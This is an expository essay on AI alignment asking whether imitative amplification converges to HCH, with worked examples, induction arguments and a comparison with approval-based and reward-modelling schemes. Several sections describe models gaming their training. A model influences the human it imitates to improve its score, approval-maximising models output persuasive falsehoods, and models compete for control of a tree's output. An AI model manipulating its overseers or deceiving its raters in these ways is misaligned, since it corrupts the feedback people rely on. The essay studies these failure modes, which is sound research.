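# Does imitative amplification converge to HCH?

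## HCH, amplification and distillation

Imitative amplification is a proposed way of training an AI model to answer questions that no person can answer alone. A person works through a hard question, using the current model to answer smaller questions along the way. The model is then trained to give the same answer by itself, in one step, and the person repeats the process with the improved model. The ideal the method is meant to reach is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a human can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Both ideas come from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. HCH is attractive partly because it consists only of human judgement. If training led to HCH, or near it, people could reason about a very capable system by asking how a very large group of humans would behave.

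### The missing training signal

A model learns from a training signal, which is a measure of how good its answers are. Sometimes a program can supply this signal, for instance by counting the score in a game of Go, or a person can supply it by labelling a picture or rating what the model did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person cannot perform them or take in enough of the situation to judge how well a machine performs them.

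A model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive, so developers tend to train it on something they can measure now instead, such as how satisfied users say they are. A model trained hard enough on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

AI systems now do software engineering, mathematical research and paid work in many occupations. As a result, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), automatic rewards miss more and more of what matters in a task, and people still have to check the output. This problem is usually called scalable oversight, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines as the question of whether a limited overseer can, with far fewer resources, evaluate and steer a more capable system. That paper lists amplification as one proposed answer, along with debate, in which AI systems argue in front of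 a judge. These are still mostly research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises amplification as building the training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sets out two assumptions this requires, using the example of defending a network. The first is that people can split a task into clear smaller parts, in this case considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The second is that people can do the very small pieces themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

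### One round of training

H is the human, M is the model, M₀ is the starting model, and Mₙ is the model after n rounds. Amp(M) is the amplified system, in which H answers a question and can ask M subquestions. This notation comes from Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Distillation trains M to reproduce the amplified system's answers directly.

A toy problem from Owain Evans, William Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, shows the mechanics. Let H be someone who can add, multiply single digits and multiply by ten, but who needs help with anything larger. One round then goes like this:

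1. Draw a question Q from the training distribution D, the pool of questions with a fixed chance of drawing each. Say Q is 84 × 19.
2. H asks M a subquestion, 80 × 19, and M answers 1520. H asks another, 4 × 19, and M answers 76.
3. H adds the two and gives the final answer A, which is 1596.
4. Record the pair (Q, A).
5. After many such questions, train M on the recorded pairs, so that it answers 1596 to 84 × 19 with no subquestions at all.

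Steps 1 to 4 are amplification and step 5 is distillation. H then uses the newly trained model in place of the old one. When asked for 384 × 19, H can now ask the model for 84 × 19 as a single subquestion, which the earlier model might have got wrong. For this to work, D has to contain the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, since M learns only from the questions in D.

At first M answers at random, so its help is worthless. H ignores it and answers the questions H can answer alone, and M learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use M's simple answers to put together slightly harder ones, which M learns next. Christiano and colleagues describe M as chasing a moving target, because Amp(M) improves whenever M does.

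The word "distillation" comes from an older technique in which a small neural network learns to reproduce the behaviour of a large one. Here, as Evans and colleagues explain, distillation compresses a slow process that calls M several times into a fast one that calls M once. Splitting a problem all the way down may take exponentially many calls in the size of the problem, whereas each round of training splits it only one level deep and uses M to answer the subproblems. The compression is not guaranteed to succeed. For example, a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even when its training data contain the correct products.

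M copies only H's final answers, so it need not work the way H worked. It may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole and never split anything. Nor does H have to be in the room for every question. In the 2018 paper a second model learned to predict H's choices of subquestion and H's final answers, and this stand-in then produced the training pairs for M. (The experiments went further and replaced the human with a hand-written algorithm.)

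Unlike multiplication, most of the intended uses don't have right answers that anyone with a calculator can check. Christiano and colleagues sketch how H might compare two designs for a public transit system by asking separately about usefulness, total cost and possible risks, then splitting the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Somebody has to decide how much disruption a faster route is worth, because no outside score settles it. The standard for a good answer exists only in how H divides the question and weighs the answers to its parts. Christiano and colleagues identify this as the main difference from AlphaZero, a game-playing program that also learns by imitating a stronger, slower version of itself, but in games whose rules determine the winner.

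### The tree of humans

If H sets the standard in every round, the natural guess is that M ends up answering as some very large arrangement of Hs would. Christiano had already defined that arrangement in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted on 29 January 2016. He imagines a human called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question Q by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer Q if he had that same machine. The definition is deliberately self-referential. Whenever Hugh consults the machine, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who also has the machine and can consult another copy.

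Give Hugh the same limited arithmetic as H, and part of the tree under 384 × 19 looks like this:

```
384 × 19 = 7296
├── 300 × 19 = 5700
│   ├── 300 × 10 = 3000
│   └── 300 × 9  = 2700
└── 84 × 19 = 1596
    ├── 80 × 19 = 1520
    └── 4 × 19  = 76
```

Each line shows one copy of Hugh and the answer it sends back up. The copy with 4 × 19 can finish alone by adding 40 and 36. The copy with 80 × 19 might pass 8 × 19 to a copy below it and multiply that copy's answer by ten.

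A commenter on the post, Vaniver, gave a less mechanical example. Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture, but he sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each. The copy working on A needs three smaller lemmas and asks for those, and the copy working on the first of them sees a proof. The same lemma might get proved thousands of times in different branches, which would be very inefficient in practice but isn't a problem for a definition.

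Whether the tree produces an answer depends on how Hugh delegates. If he passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends. If he asks only about questions smaller than his own and answers the smallest himself, every chain stops. Where chains do not stop, the definition can fail to pick out one machine. For example, if Hugh repeats whatever answer the machine gives him, any machine answers as he would, so every machine satisfies the definition. Replying to a reader, Christiano accepted that in such cases a whole class of machines satisfies the definition, some of them possibly bad, and said he would not count on a training method to find a good one.

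In the notation of the previous section, Hugh's machine is a model M that answers every question as Amp(M) does. Such a model is a fixed point of amplification, meaning that another round, if carried out perfectly, would leave it unchanged. Hubinger introduces HCH as the fixed point of Amp.

HCH is also a family of ideals more than a single one, since it varies with the human and with how long each copy may think. One reader asked Christiano about a finite version with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thought each, which is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that, with one extension to the set-up, this version could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity. He added that it depends on the human and that most people are less optimistic. The reader was also less optimistic, arguing that a day is too short to become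 fluent in calculus.

### Predicting HCH and building HCHᴾ

Nobody can run the full tree, so Christiano also defined versions that could be built. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This is easy to confuse with "P's prediction of HCH", but Christiano warned that the two are "totally different". He gave parallel definitions for reinforcement learning and for prediction markets.

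In the multiplication tree, suppose P makes one mistake and predicts 66 as the answer to 4 × 19. A human who consults HCHᴾ about 84 × 19 receives 1520 and 66, adds them correctly and says 1586. The correct prediction of what that human says is therefore 1586, and P can output it without making another mistake. One level up, the human adds 5700 and 1586 and says 7286. For a predictor of HCH itself, the correct answer would be 7296 regardless of that mistake, because the copies inside HCH consult perfect imitations. The predictor might reach 7296 without ever considering 4 × 19.

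This is a reason to expect, as Christiano did, that HCHᴾ will make worse predictions than HCH. But people can collect training data for HCHᴾ, by questioning the current predictor and writing an answer, while nobody can collect examples of what HCH said. A second version of the post, *Humans consulting HCH* on Arbital, likewise argues that people cannot provide feedback on the scores HCH would assign, so conventional techniques have nothing to train on.

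Imitative amplification is on the buildable side of this divide, with M in the role of P. If the rounds converge, so that M's answers are its best predictions of how a human consulting M would answer, then M is an HCHᴾ by definition. M satisfies the definition of HCH only if those predictions are also exact. HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, and Christiano's intuition in the 2016 post was that it would probably be less capable.

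### Where the names come from

Christiano had written about many variants of the process before he called it HCH, and he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, with the idea of a recursive acronym. Christiano's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a similar process, in which Hugh rates the actions proposed by an assistant, Arthur. Hugh may consult Arthur while rating them, and he oversees that help in the same way. The recursion is the same, but Arthur's actions are meant to earn Hugh's approval rather than copy what Hugh would do.

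The training method went through several names. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (March 2018) responds to descriptions called "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". His main complaint was that the scheme had many free variables and he could see no single consistent way to set them all. The October 2018 paper used "Iterated Amplification", while Evans and colleagues kept "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" and its abbreviation, IDA.

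Iterated amplification can use training methods other than imitation. In *Iterated Amplification*, the collection of his posts, Christiano presents the method as a general outline that allows different learning algorithms to be substituted. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a 2018 guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes distillation as a combination of imitation, reinforcement learning and training for robustness. It calls the belief that the agenda relies on imitation alone a common misconception. A claim about what iterated amplification converges to is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of distillation.

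In what Hubinger (2020) calls "imitative amplification", that choice is to train M to imitate Amp(M), and to keep doing so as M changes. Hubinger also defines the term more broadly, by purpose, as any training procedure that tries to approximate HCH as closely as possible, and gives imitating a human who consults the model as the concrete example. The two definitions coincide only if the concrete scheme approaches HCH.

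Christiano has since moved on to related methods. He later commented under *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* that the algorithm was "still not really fleshed out" and that HCH limits the capabilities of the algorithm's successor, imitative generalization, in basically the same way.

Hubinger states that HCH is the limit of imitative amplification, and adds in a footnote that reaching it requires a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which means infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Does the scheme reach HCH if every round of imitation is perfect? And since no real round is perfect, what does being close to HCH guarantee about a model?

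## Why perfect imitation leads to HCH

Suppose that after each round of training M answers every question exactly as the amplified system would have. Then Mₙ₊₁ = Amp(Mₙ), and the answers of the n-th model depend only on H and on the starting model. It helps to treat H as a fixed rule: given the same question and the same replies to the same subquestions, H always gives the same answer. (A human who might answer in several ways gives a probability distribution over answers instead, and the argument runs the same way with distributions.)

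### The induction on rounds

M₁ is Amp(M₀), so it answers as one human consulting M₀ would. M₂ answers as a human consulting M₁ would, which amounts to a human consulting humans who consult M₀. In general, if Mₙ answers like a tree with n layers of humans and M₀ at the leaves, then Mₙ₊₁ answers like a human consulting such trees, which is a tree with n + 1 layers. This holds for any H. Rafael Harth described much the same recursion in a comment under Christiano's post on HCH, and concluded that reaching the limit would take infinitely many training steps. But a finite number of steps can be enough for any single question.

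To see why, define the depth of a question. The depth is 1 if H answers the question with no help. Otherwise, it is one more than the greatest depth among the subquestions H asks while answering inside HCH. The depth is finite when every chain of subquestions below the question ends. The claim is that M_d and every later model give HCH's answer to every question of depth d or less.

1. At depth 1, H doesn't consult the model. M₁ and all later models therefore give H's unaided answer, which is also HCH's answer.
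2. Suppose the claim holds up to depth d, and take a question of depth d + 1. The model from round d + 1 answers as H would with M_d to consult. H's opening subquestion depends only on the question itself and has depth d or less, so M_d returns HCH's answer to it. H is now in exactly the position of a human inside HCH, so H asks the same next subquestion, gets HCH's answer again, and continues like this to the same final answer. Later models do the same.

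The argument holds for any M₀, because by round d M₀ sits d layers below the question and no chain reaches that far. In earlier rounds, bad replies may lead H to ask subquestions that nobody inside HCH would ask, but this stops mattering once the replies are right. The same steps show that there is only one fixed point on questions of finite depth, because any two models that amplification leaves unchanged must agree at depth 1, therefore at depth 2, and so on.

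The number of rounds can be very large. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses a similar induction to work out how hard a problem the fixed point can solve. H receives a snapshot of a running program and carries out one step. If that step finishes the program, H reports the result; otherwise, H passes the new snapshot to M. Each human does very little work, but a model at the fixed point returns the result of the whole run. This covers every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that can be solved with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, though they may take exponentially many steps. But a run of a million steps has a depth of about a million, so a model that couldn't answer any of these questions at first would need about a million rounds. And if H's questions come at every depth, there is no round after which the model gives HCH's answers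 to all of them.

### Adding up 64 numbers

A question's depth depends heavily on how H splits it. Suppose H can add two numbers at a time. Given a list with one number, H answers with that number. Given a longer list, H cuts it in half, asks M for the sum of each half and adds the two replies. If either reply is "don't know", H also answers "don't know". M₀ answers "don't know" to every question.

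In the first round, H can answer for lists of one number without help. For a list of two, H asks M₀ about each half and gets "don't know" both times, so M₁ handles only lists of one number. In the next round, H can ask M₁ about each half of a two-number list, so M₂ handles those as well. The maximum length doubles with each round after that.

| Model | Longest list it can sum | Humans in the equivalent tree |
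|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | 0 |
| M₁ | 1 | 1 |
| M₂ | 2 | 3 |
| M₃ | 4 | 7 |
| M₄ | 8 | 15 |
| M₅ | 16 | 31 |
| M₆ | 32 | 63 |
| M₇ | 64 | 127 |

For a list of 64 numbers, M₇ gives in one step the answer that 127 people would reach together, although nobody in training asked more than two subquestions about any list. M₈ and all later models give the same answer.

If M₀ instead answers "0" to everything, M₆ gives 0 as the sum of the 64 numbers, because it answers like a tree with 64 zeros at the bottom. M₇ still gives the correct sum. If M₀ can already sum lists of 16, M₂ is enough. So the starting model affects how soon the right answer arrives but not what the answer is. H's method matters more, because if H set aside one number and asked M for the sum of the others, a list of 64 would have depth 64 rather than 7.

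Richard Kennaway, another commenter under Christiano's post, wondered what anyone gains from this. If Hugh asks only for things he could have worked out himself, he gets the answer he would have reached alone, only faster. That is true in this example, since one patient person could add the 64 numbers. But the main purpose of distillation is speed, and a tree may represent more work than any person could do in a lifetime.

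### When chains do not end

The induction has no base case if H consults the model about every question. If H repeats whatever the model says, training has no mismatch to correct, so M₀ never changes, whether its answers are good or terrible.

H could also ask M the same yes-or-no question and give the opposite answer. If M₀ answers yes, M₁ answers no, M₂ answers yes, and so on forever. No model that gives a definite answer is a fixed point, but one that answers at random can be. If M answers yes with probability p, H answers yes with probability 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is 50%. Full replacement still doesn't converge to 50%, since a model that starts at 90% goes to 10%, then back to 90%.

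Small partial updates do get there. Suppose each round moves M only a tenth of the way towards its target. From 90% it goes to 82% and then 75.6%, and the gap to 50% shrinks by a fifth every round. (Christiano and colleagues also used averaging in their 2018 runs, which come up in the section on experiments.)

Existence, uniqueness and convergence are therefore three separate claims:

| What H does | Does a fixed point exist? | Is it the only one? | Does full replacement converge? |
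|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the list | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 7 rounds for 64 numbers |
| Repeats the model | Yes | No, every model is one | Yes, but only to M₀ |
| Gives the opposite of a definite yes or no | No | – | No |
| Gives the opposite of a random yes or no | Yes, at 50% | Yes | Only from 50% |

Researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction, where a model's predictions change what it is trying to predict. Amplification has the same structure because M's replies influence the human answers that M is then trained to match. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) gives the standard conditions for fixed points. A fixed point exists if the outcome probabilities change continuously with the prediction. It is unique if they also always change by at most some constant fraction (less than 1) of the change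 in the prediction. The H who gives the opposite answer narrowly fails the second condition, since H's answer moves exactly as far as M's.

Their main example has several fixed points. A newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on that prediction. Under the assumed reader response, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. The starting point determines which one retraining approaches, whereas in the 64-number example it had no lasting effect. Under repeated full replacement, their formula takes a first prediction of 50% to 47.6% and then down towards 10%, while it takes a first prediction of 70% to 71.8% and then up towards 90%.

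Convergence theorems in this field usually require the data to respond only weakly to the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a typical theorem, in which retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is smooth and curved enough and the data are not too sensitive to the model. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that retraining converges on a wider class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, which fits the gain from partial updates above. The induction for HCH doesn't require a weak response, and it holds however sharply H reacts to a single digit in a reply, so long as every chain of subquestions ends.

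### Answers that keep themselves going

In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it worried that some of the many fixed points might be harmful. For example, HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into giving the same answer, or it could be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof.

If every chain ends, the universal answer cannot be a fixed point. H answers depth-1 questions without reading anything from the model, so a fixed point must give H's own unaided answer to those. At depth 2, H reads only those answers, and so on up. A conviction that rests on nothing except other copies' conviction has nowhere to start. (The argument gives no protection against text that H would write unaided, or that honest answers would lead H to write.)

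But chains can fail to end for innocent reasons. Suppose H begins every question by asking the model, "What should I keep in mind when answering questions?" The copy who receives that question begins by asking it too, and so does the next one. A universal answer could persist in this chain indefinitely and affect even simple arithmetic. Christiano told cousin_it that ruling out such bad solutions would take further work.

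Two suggestions in the same discussion show what some of that work might look like. Kennaway suggested the rule described earlier, that Hugh asks only questions smaller than his own. Vaniver suggested passing along a number that records how far the original question has been split. H could use this number as a budget. A copy with six levels left would give five to each copy below it, and a copy with none left would have to answer alone. Every chain would then end, but the model would converge to a tree of limited depth, and questions that need more levels would be left unfinished or answered badly.

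*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about uniqueness. If people are careful enough that every subquestion is a strict reduction of the original, with no loops or endless deferral, imitative amplification should in theory have only one fixed point. The paper cautions that this may not hold in practice, because people may not always manage a strict reduction and real training only goes to a finite depth. If there are several fixed points, the one that training reaches seems to depend on how the early models make their predictions.

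The paper's concern is that a model already good at predicting the world might work out that it is part of an amplification process and skip ahead to predicting what the finished model will say. In one way this is harmless, since the developers would get the same result sooner. But if early models all predict the same final result, their predictions can help bring it about. If they favoured the result that was easiest to predict, that result could be very unsafe. They might also predict something else, such as a hostile AI pretending to take part in the process. Later models trying to predict the outcome would then have to take that AI into account.

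When Mₙ₊₁ equals Amp(Mₙ) exactly, M₁ must answer as a human consulting M₀ would, so it has no freedom to predict the end of training. The only free choice is M₀. Its influence disappears on questions of finite depth, but may last forever on other questions. The worry about later models applies when imitation is imperfect, or when training hasn't yet settled what a model should say.

### Why the target has to stay fixed

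In each round, H's recorded answer stays fixed while the trainer changes M to match it. The induction depends on this. Otherwise, M could shrink the gap between its answers and H's by giving replies that move H's answers towards its own, instead of by imitating H.

The 64-number example shows how the second could go wrong. Suppose training draws lists of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers equally often, and a model answers "don't know" to all of them. H, consulting that model, also answers "don't know" to every list longer than one, so the model matches H on six questions out of seven without adding any numbers. A model that attempts the sums but misses its target on a fifth of the questions has a worse score. If the score counts M's influence on H, training favors the model that always answers "don't know". With fixed targets, the next round corrects that model on lists of one number, the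 round after that on lists of two, and so on up to 64.

A model that could match H perfectly would have no reason to cheat like this in the 64-number example. When H's answers are partly random, even a perfect predictor can score better by influencing them. Suppose M states a probability p that H will say yes, and H then says yes with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 60%. M's penalty is the squared difference between its stated probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. At the fixed point, the average penalty is 0.24. If M says 100% instead, H says yes 80% of the time and the average penalty drops to 0.20. M is now wrong by 20 percentage points but scores better because it has made H more predictable. If the trainer holds the target fixed in each round, M's stated probability goes from 100% to 80%, 70%, 65% and on towards 60%.

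Oesterheld and colleagues proved that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule that rewards honest probabilities when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring prediction was on average 0.152 from the fixed point, where the largest possible distance is about 1.41. These are toy settings, so the gap for a real H could be quite different.

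*Performative Prediction* (2020) had already named the two solutions. A performatively stable model is the best response to the data it produces, and training toward a fixed target aims for this solution. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model's influence on the data is taken into account. The paper shows that the two can be close together under suitable conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem whose only stable model has the highest error of any model by that same measure.

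A trainer can hold the target fixed but can't directly control what the model optimizes for. Hubinger warns that a model that optimizes for its score in later rounds might make its output simpler, and therefore less useful, so that the human consulting it becomes easier to predict. He wants the model to be myopic, meaning that it chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by the answer's consequences.

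Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that myopic training in general makes models much safer. In myopic training, a model gets feedback on each action alone and no credit for later results. A supervisor who wants to train a capable model this way has to estimate where each action will lead, and the model can then do well by planning ahead or by manipulating those estimates. Hubinger replied that this argument doesn't apply to imitative amplification, because H never rates the model's answer or its effects. H only answers the question, and the loss measures the distance between H's answer and the model's. Ngo accepted this as a reasonable point, though he didn't expect imitative amplification to be competitive with other methods.

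They still disagreed about what goes on inside the model. Ngo asked what in the training would favour a model that tries to be as close to HCH as possible over one that pursues whatever HCH is pursuing. Having fixed targets doesn't resolve that question. The disagreement doesn't affect the argument in the ideal case, because perfect imitation determines every answer whatever the model's reasons for giving it, but it matters once there are answers that imitation doesn't determine.

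### What the ideal case assumes

Each idealisation in Hubinger's footnote (a perfect predictor on all possible inputs, with unlimited data, model size and training time) serves a specific purpose in the argument.

- The predictor has to be perfect because each step of the induction replaces the model's reply with HCH's exact answer. A reply that is slightly off can change everything above it, and a later section works out how such errors grow.
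- It has to be perfect on all inputs because H may ask anything. The formal version in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* draws training questions from a distribution that gives every question some chance of appearing.
- Any finite set of examples leaves some questions out, and the examples alone do not settle how M will answer those.
- Model size matters because M must produce in a single call what a whole tree of humans produces together.
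- Time enters twice. Every round has to run until no mismatch is left, and the number of rounds has to reach the depth of the question.

The requirement on size may be impossible to meet exactly. A commenter under Hubinger's post pointed out that the fixed point would solve problems outside P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This assumes that PSPACE is larger than P, which most complexity theorists believe. If no physical machine can solve such problems, no physical machine can be the fixed point, and safety arguments about the fixed point do not automatically carry over to anything people can build. Another commenter answered that real models will fall short of the optimum, but that knowing the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm would succeed with unlimited resources is some reason to trust it with limited ones.

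Imitative amplification converges to HCH only if chains of subquestions end, a condition Hubinger's footnote doesn't mention. Even with unlimited resources, an H who repeats the model's answers would leave M₀ unchanged.

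## Training schemes whose limit is not HCH

The induction in the previous section relies on each new model answering as H would after consulting the old one. Other versions of iterated amplification keep H, M and the repeated rounds but train M on something other than H's answers, usually a rating. Unrolling them round by round gives a different tree, which in most cases contains optimising models as well as humans.

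### Approval in place of imitation

In approval-based amplification, M proposes an answer and H only rates it, with help from the current model. Training pushes M towards answers that H rates highly.

Suppose H, when asked a certain question, would write answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If shown these answers, H would rate A at 0.8 and B at 0.6. H would never write answer C, a persuasive falsehood, but would rate it at 0.95.

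A model that imitates H perfectly gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, for an average rating of 0.74. A model that maximizes approval perfectly always gives C, which is rated 0.95. If C didn't exist, the approval-maximizing model would always give A and be rated 0.8, which is better than H's average because the model never gives B. Maximizing approval removes H's weaker answers, and for the same reason it leads the model to C.

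In the next round, when H asks this question while working on a larger one, H reads C where HCH would have supplied A or B. The model also helps H rate answers. Suppose H asks it whether C is true. If it replies "no" and gives a good reason, H might lower C's rating to 0.1, and the next model would give A. But training also selected that reply for the rating H would give it, so if H finds a confident "yes" more convincing, the model answers "yes" and C keeps its rating of 0.95. Another round can therefore correct the mistake or entrench it, depending on how well H judges answers to the question of whether C is true.

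M₁ gives the answers that H rates highest when H can consult M₀. M₂ gives the answers that H rates highest when H can consult M₁, and so on. Hubinger describes the limit as a tree of humans interspersed with models, in which each model maximises the approval of the human below it, and that human consults the next model down. Each model's objective therefore depends on a different subtree.

This scheme can still converge. If H can rate every possible answer to a question without help, M₁'s choice doesn't depend on M₀, and convergence extends from there to deeper questions, as it did for imitation. The conditions are somewhat stricter than for imitation, because H's checking must terminate for every answer M might propose, including very strange ones, and M can pick either of two answers that tie for the top rating. When training does converge, the limit is the approval tree.

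Christiano had defined the corresponding fixed point, max-HCH, alongside HCH. It is the output of a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards) that maximises the score humans consulting max-HCH would give that output. He contrasted this with a scheme in which the algorithm maximises the score given by HCH itself, so that there is one optimising model at the top and only humans underneath. He thought the second scheme much more likely to produce good actions, but, as with predicting HCH, there is nothing to train it on. In the example, the people checking C would consult only other people, so no model would have shaped the replies to please them, although they could still all be fooled.

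### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, puts a reward model between H's judgement and the agent being trained. The reward model learns from a user's feedback to predict the user's judgements, and the agent learns by reinforcement to score well with the reward model. When the user cannot judge a task alone, agents trained earlier in the same way help with the evaluation.

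If an agent writes fantasy novels, for example, reading every draft would take the user far too long, so a helper agent summarises the plot, checks the spelling, traces how the characters develop and comments on the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. But the user has to think of everything that matters, because if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may push it in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split up the evaluation and another point out what the split omits.

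H therefore splits up the evaluation but not the task itself. The same paper illustrates the imitative alternative with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert would ask for the population, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, and a model would learn to reason in the same steps. Under recursive reward modelling, the agent could reach a figure by any method, and the user would need help only to judge it. Leike and colleagues saw the imitative route as aiming for systems that are easier to interpret and trust, but thought it might not be economically competitive.

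According to Hubinger, the limit is the approval tree with reward modelling in place of approval. This limit is harder to describe because nobody knows what even one perfect round of reward modelling would produce. The rewards can also cover a long series of actions, so the models may learn long-term strategies that rating each answer separately wouldn't encourage. Hubinger warns that if models in different parts of the tree came to value different final outputs, they could compete for control of the tree's final output.

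### Inferred rewards and market forecasts

A trainer can also let H demonstrate answers, infer a reward that would explain them, and then optimise that reward. Whether this leads to HCH depends on what the inferred reward is for.

One use is to get a better imitation. Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that works this way. At each step, the algorithm finds a score that separates the expert from every strategy the learner has tried, and the learner then looks for a strategy that scores like the expert. Abbeel and Ng call the score a reward, but it need not match what the expert wants. If the process continues until no score separates M from H, M has imitated H, and repeated rounds lead to HCH as before.

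The other use is to optimise the inferred reward directly. H wrote A more often than B, so a learner might infer that H values A more and that B was a mistake. Optimising that reward gives A every time, which may well be an improvement but isn't what H does. H never wrote C, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about it, and its reward depends on how the learner generalises. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out, behaviour alone can't determine the reward, because a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. The limit is another mixed tree, with models that optimise guesses about what the humans want.

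Christiano's HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a prediction market as the forecaster. Traders bet on what a human will say, and the human may first consult the market's estimates on other questions. The market predicts H, the same target as in imitative amplification, so exact estimates would make it HCH wherever chains of questions end. Christiano doubted that the market version could be as capable as its participants, but guessed that max-HCH could probably match the algorithm behind it. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* concludes that the best prediction of a human one should expect to get doesn't, in general, give good predictions of HCH, although it does give a similar model of computation that looks useful.

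### Turning approval back into imitation

A trainer could try to recover HCH from approval by changing what H rates. In a footnote, Hubinger considers having H rate how far M's answer is from what H would have done before seeing that answer. H's own answer would then get the best rating, and the models in the tree couldn't improve their ratings by being persuasive.

Hubinger doubts that this works with a human doing the measuring. H still reads M's answer before rating it, which could change how H thinks about the rating. Someone who wrote A and then reads C might decide that C is what they had meant. An automatic measure of distance would avoid this, but the scheme would then be ordinary imitation.

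A further problem arises if H's answers are partly random. Suppose H answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the rating is 1 when M's answer matches the one H wrote and 0 otherwise. A model that reproduces this mixture matches H 58% of the time, while a model that always answers A matches 70% of the time. Maximising the rating therefore produces H's most common answer instead of the mixture. To recover HCH exactly, either H must always answer the same question in the same way, or M must state probabilities and the trainer must score them with a proper scoring rule.

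William Saunders, who worked with Evans on the multiplication example, went further and argued that, given unlimited computation, imitation-based and reinforcement-learning-based amplification can perform the same tasks in much the same way. H could go through every possible answer to a question, ask the model to rate each one, and write down the highest-rated answer. A model that imitated this H would reach the same limit as approval training. Conversely, a trainer could turn imitation into reinforcement learning by giving a reward of 1 for the amplified system's answer and 0 for any other.

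Wei Dai replied that it wasn't clear why an imitator should look for the highest-rated answer. If H searches only a few options, perhaps out of concern for safety, a good imitation of H should reproduce the limited search. Rohin Shah agreed that both of Saunders's schemes sounded like reinforcement learning. Shah took imitation to mean running the amplified system many times, recording its answers and training on the records. Saunders answered that H could still choose to search exhaustively. He thought it might be hard to rule this out while keeping the system capable.

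Much of this disagreement comes down to which H is in the tree. For the H who writes A or B, HCH gives A or B. For an H who tries every answer and returns the one with the top rating, HCH gives C, even though the tree contains nobody but humans. Imitative amplification converges to HCH in both cases. Saunders is right that some version of HCH behaves like the approval tree, but Dai and Shah are right that the two schemes come apart when H is the same cautious person in both. (Rewarding only an exact match also runs into the problem with random answers, so the translation back from imitation is not perfect either.)

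Dai also asked whether long training would eventually produce an answer that exploits a weakness in the rater, and then reinforce it. Saunders agreed, and thought both schemes had this problem. He hoped the rater could use more computation on each answer as the number of attempts grew, so that it would catch every bad answer. Dai suggested quantilisation, which picks at random from the better answers instead of always taking the best one.

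### Mixed objectives

Many proposals combine imitation with a reward. To see where such a mixture leads, suppose M maximises its average rating plus w times the average log-probability it gives to H's answer, which is a standard measure of how well a model imitates. With the ratings from the A, B and C example, the best possible model answers as follows (percentages are rounded):

| Weight on imitation, w | A | B | C |
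|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (approval only) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 9% | 45% |
| 1 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Imitation only | 70% | 30% | 0% |

C drops out once w exceeds about 0.18, because the gain from C's higher rating is then smaller than the loss from taking probability away from A and B. But the answers still lean towards A at any finite weight, and they approach H's mixture only as the reward becomes negligible.

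Hubinger considers a scheme in which M imitates the amplified system and also earns rewards for helping H do well in some environment. If the trainer gradually reduces the weight on the reward to zero (annealing), the limit is HCH. If the trainer instead removes the imitation term, the limit is whatever model does best in that environment. A third option is to maximise the reward while keeping M within a fixed distance of HCH. The resulting model is near HCH by the chosen distance measure, and its safety depends on what a deviation of that size can do.

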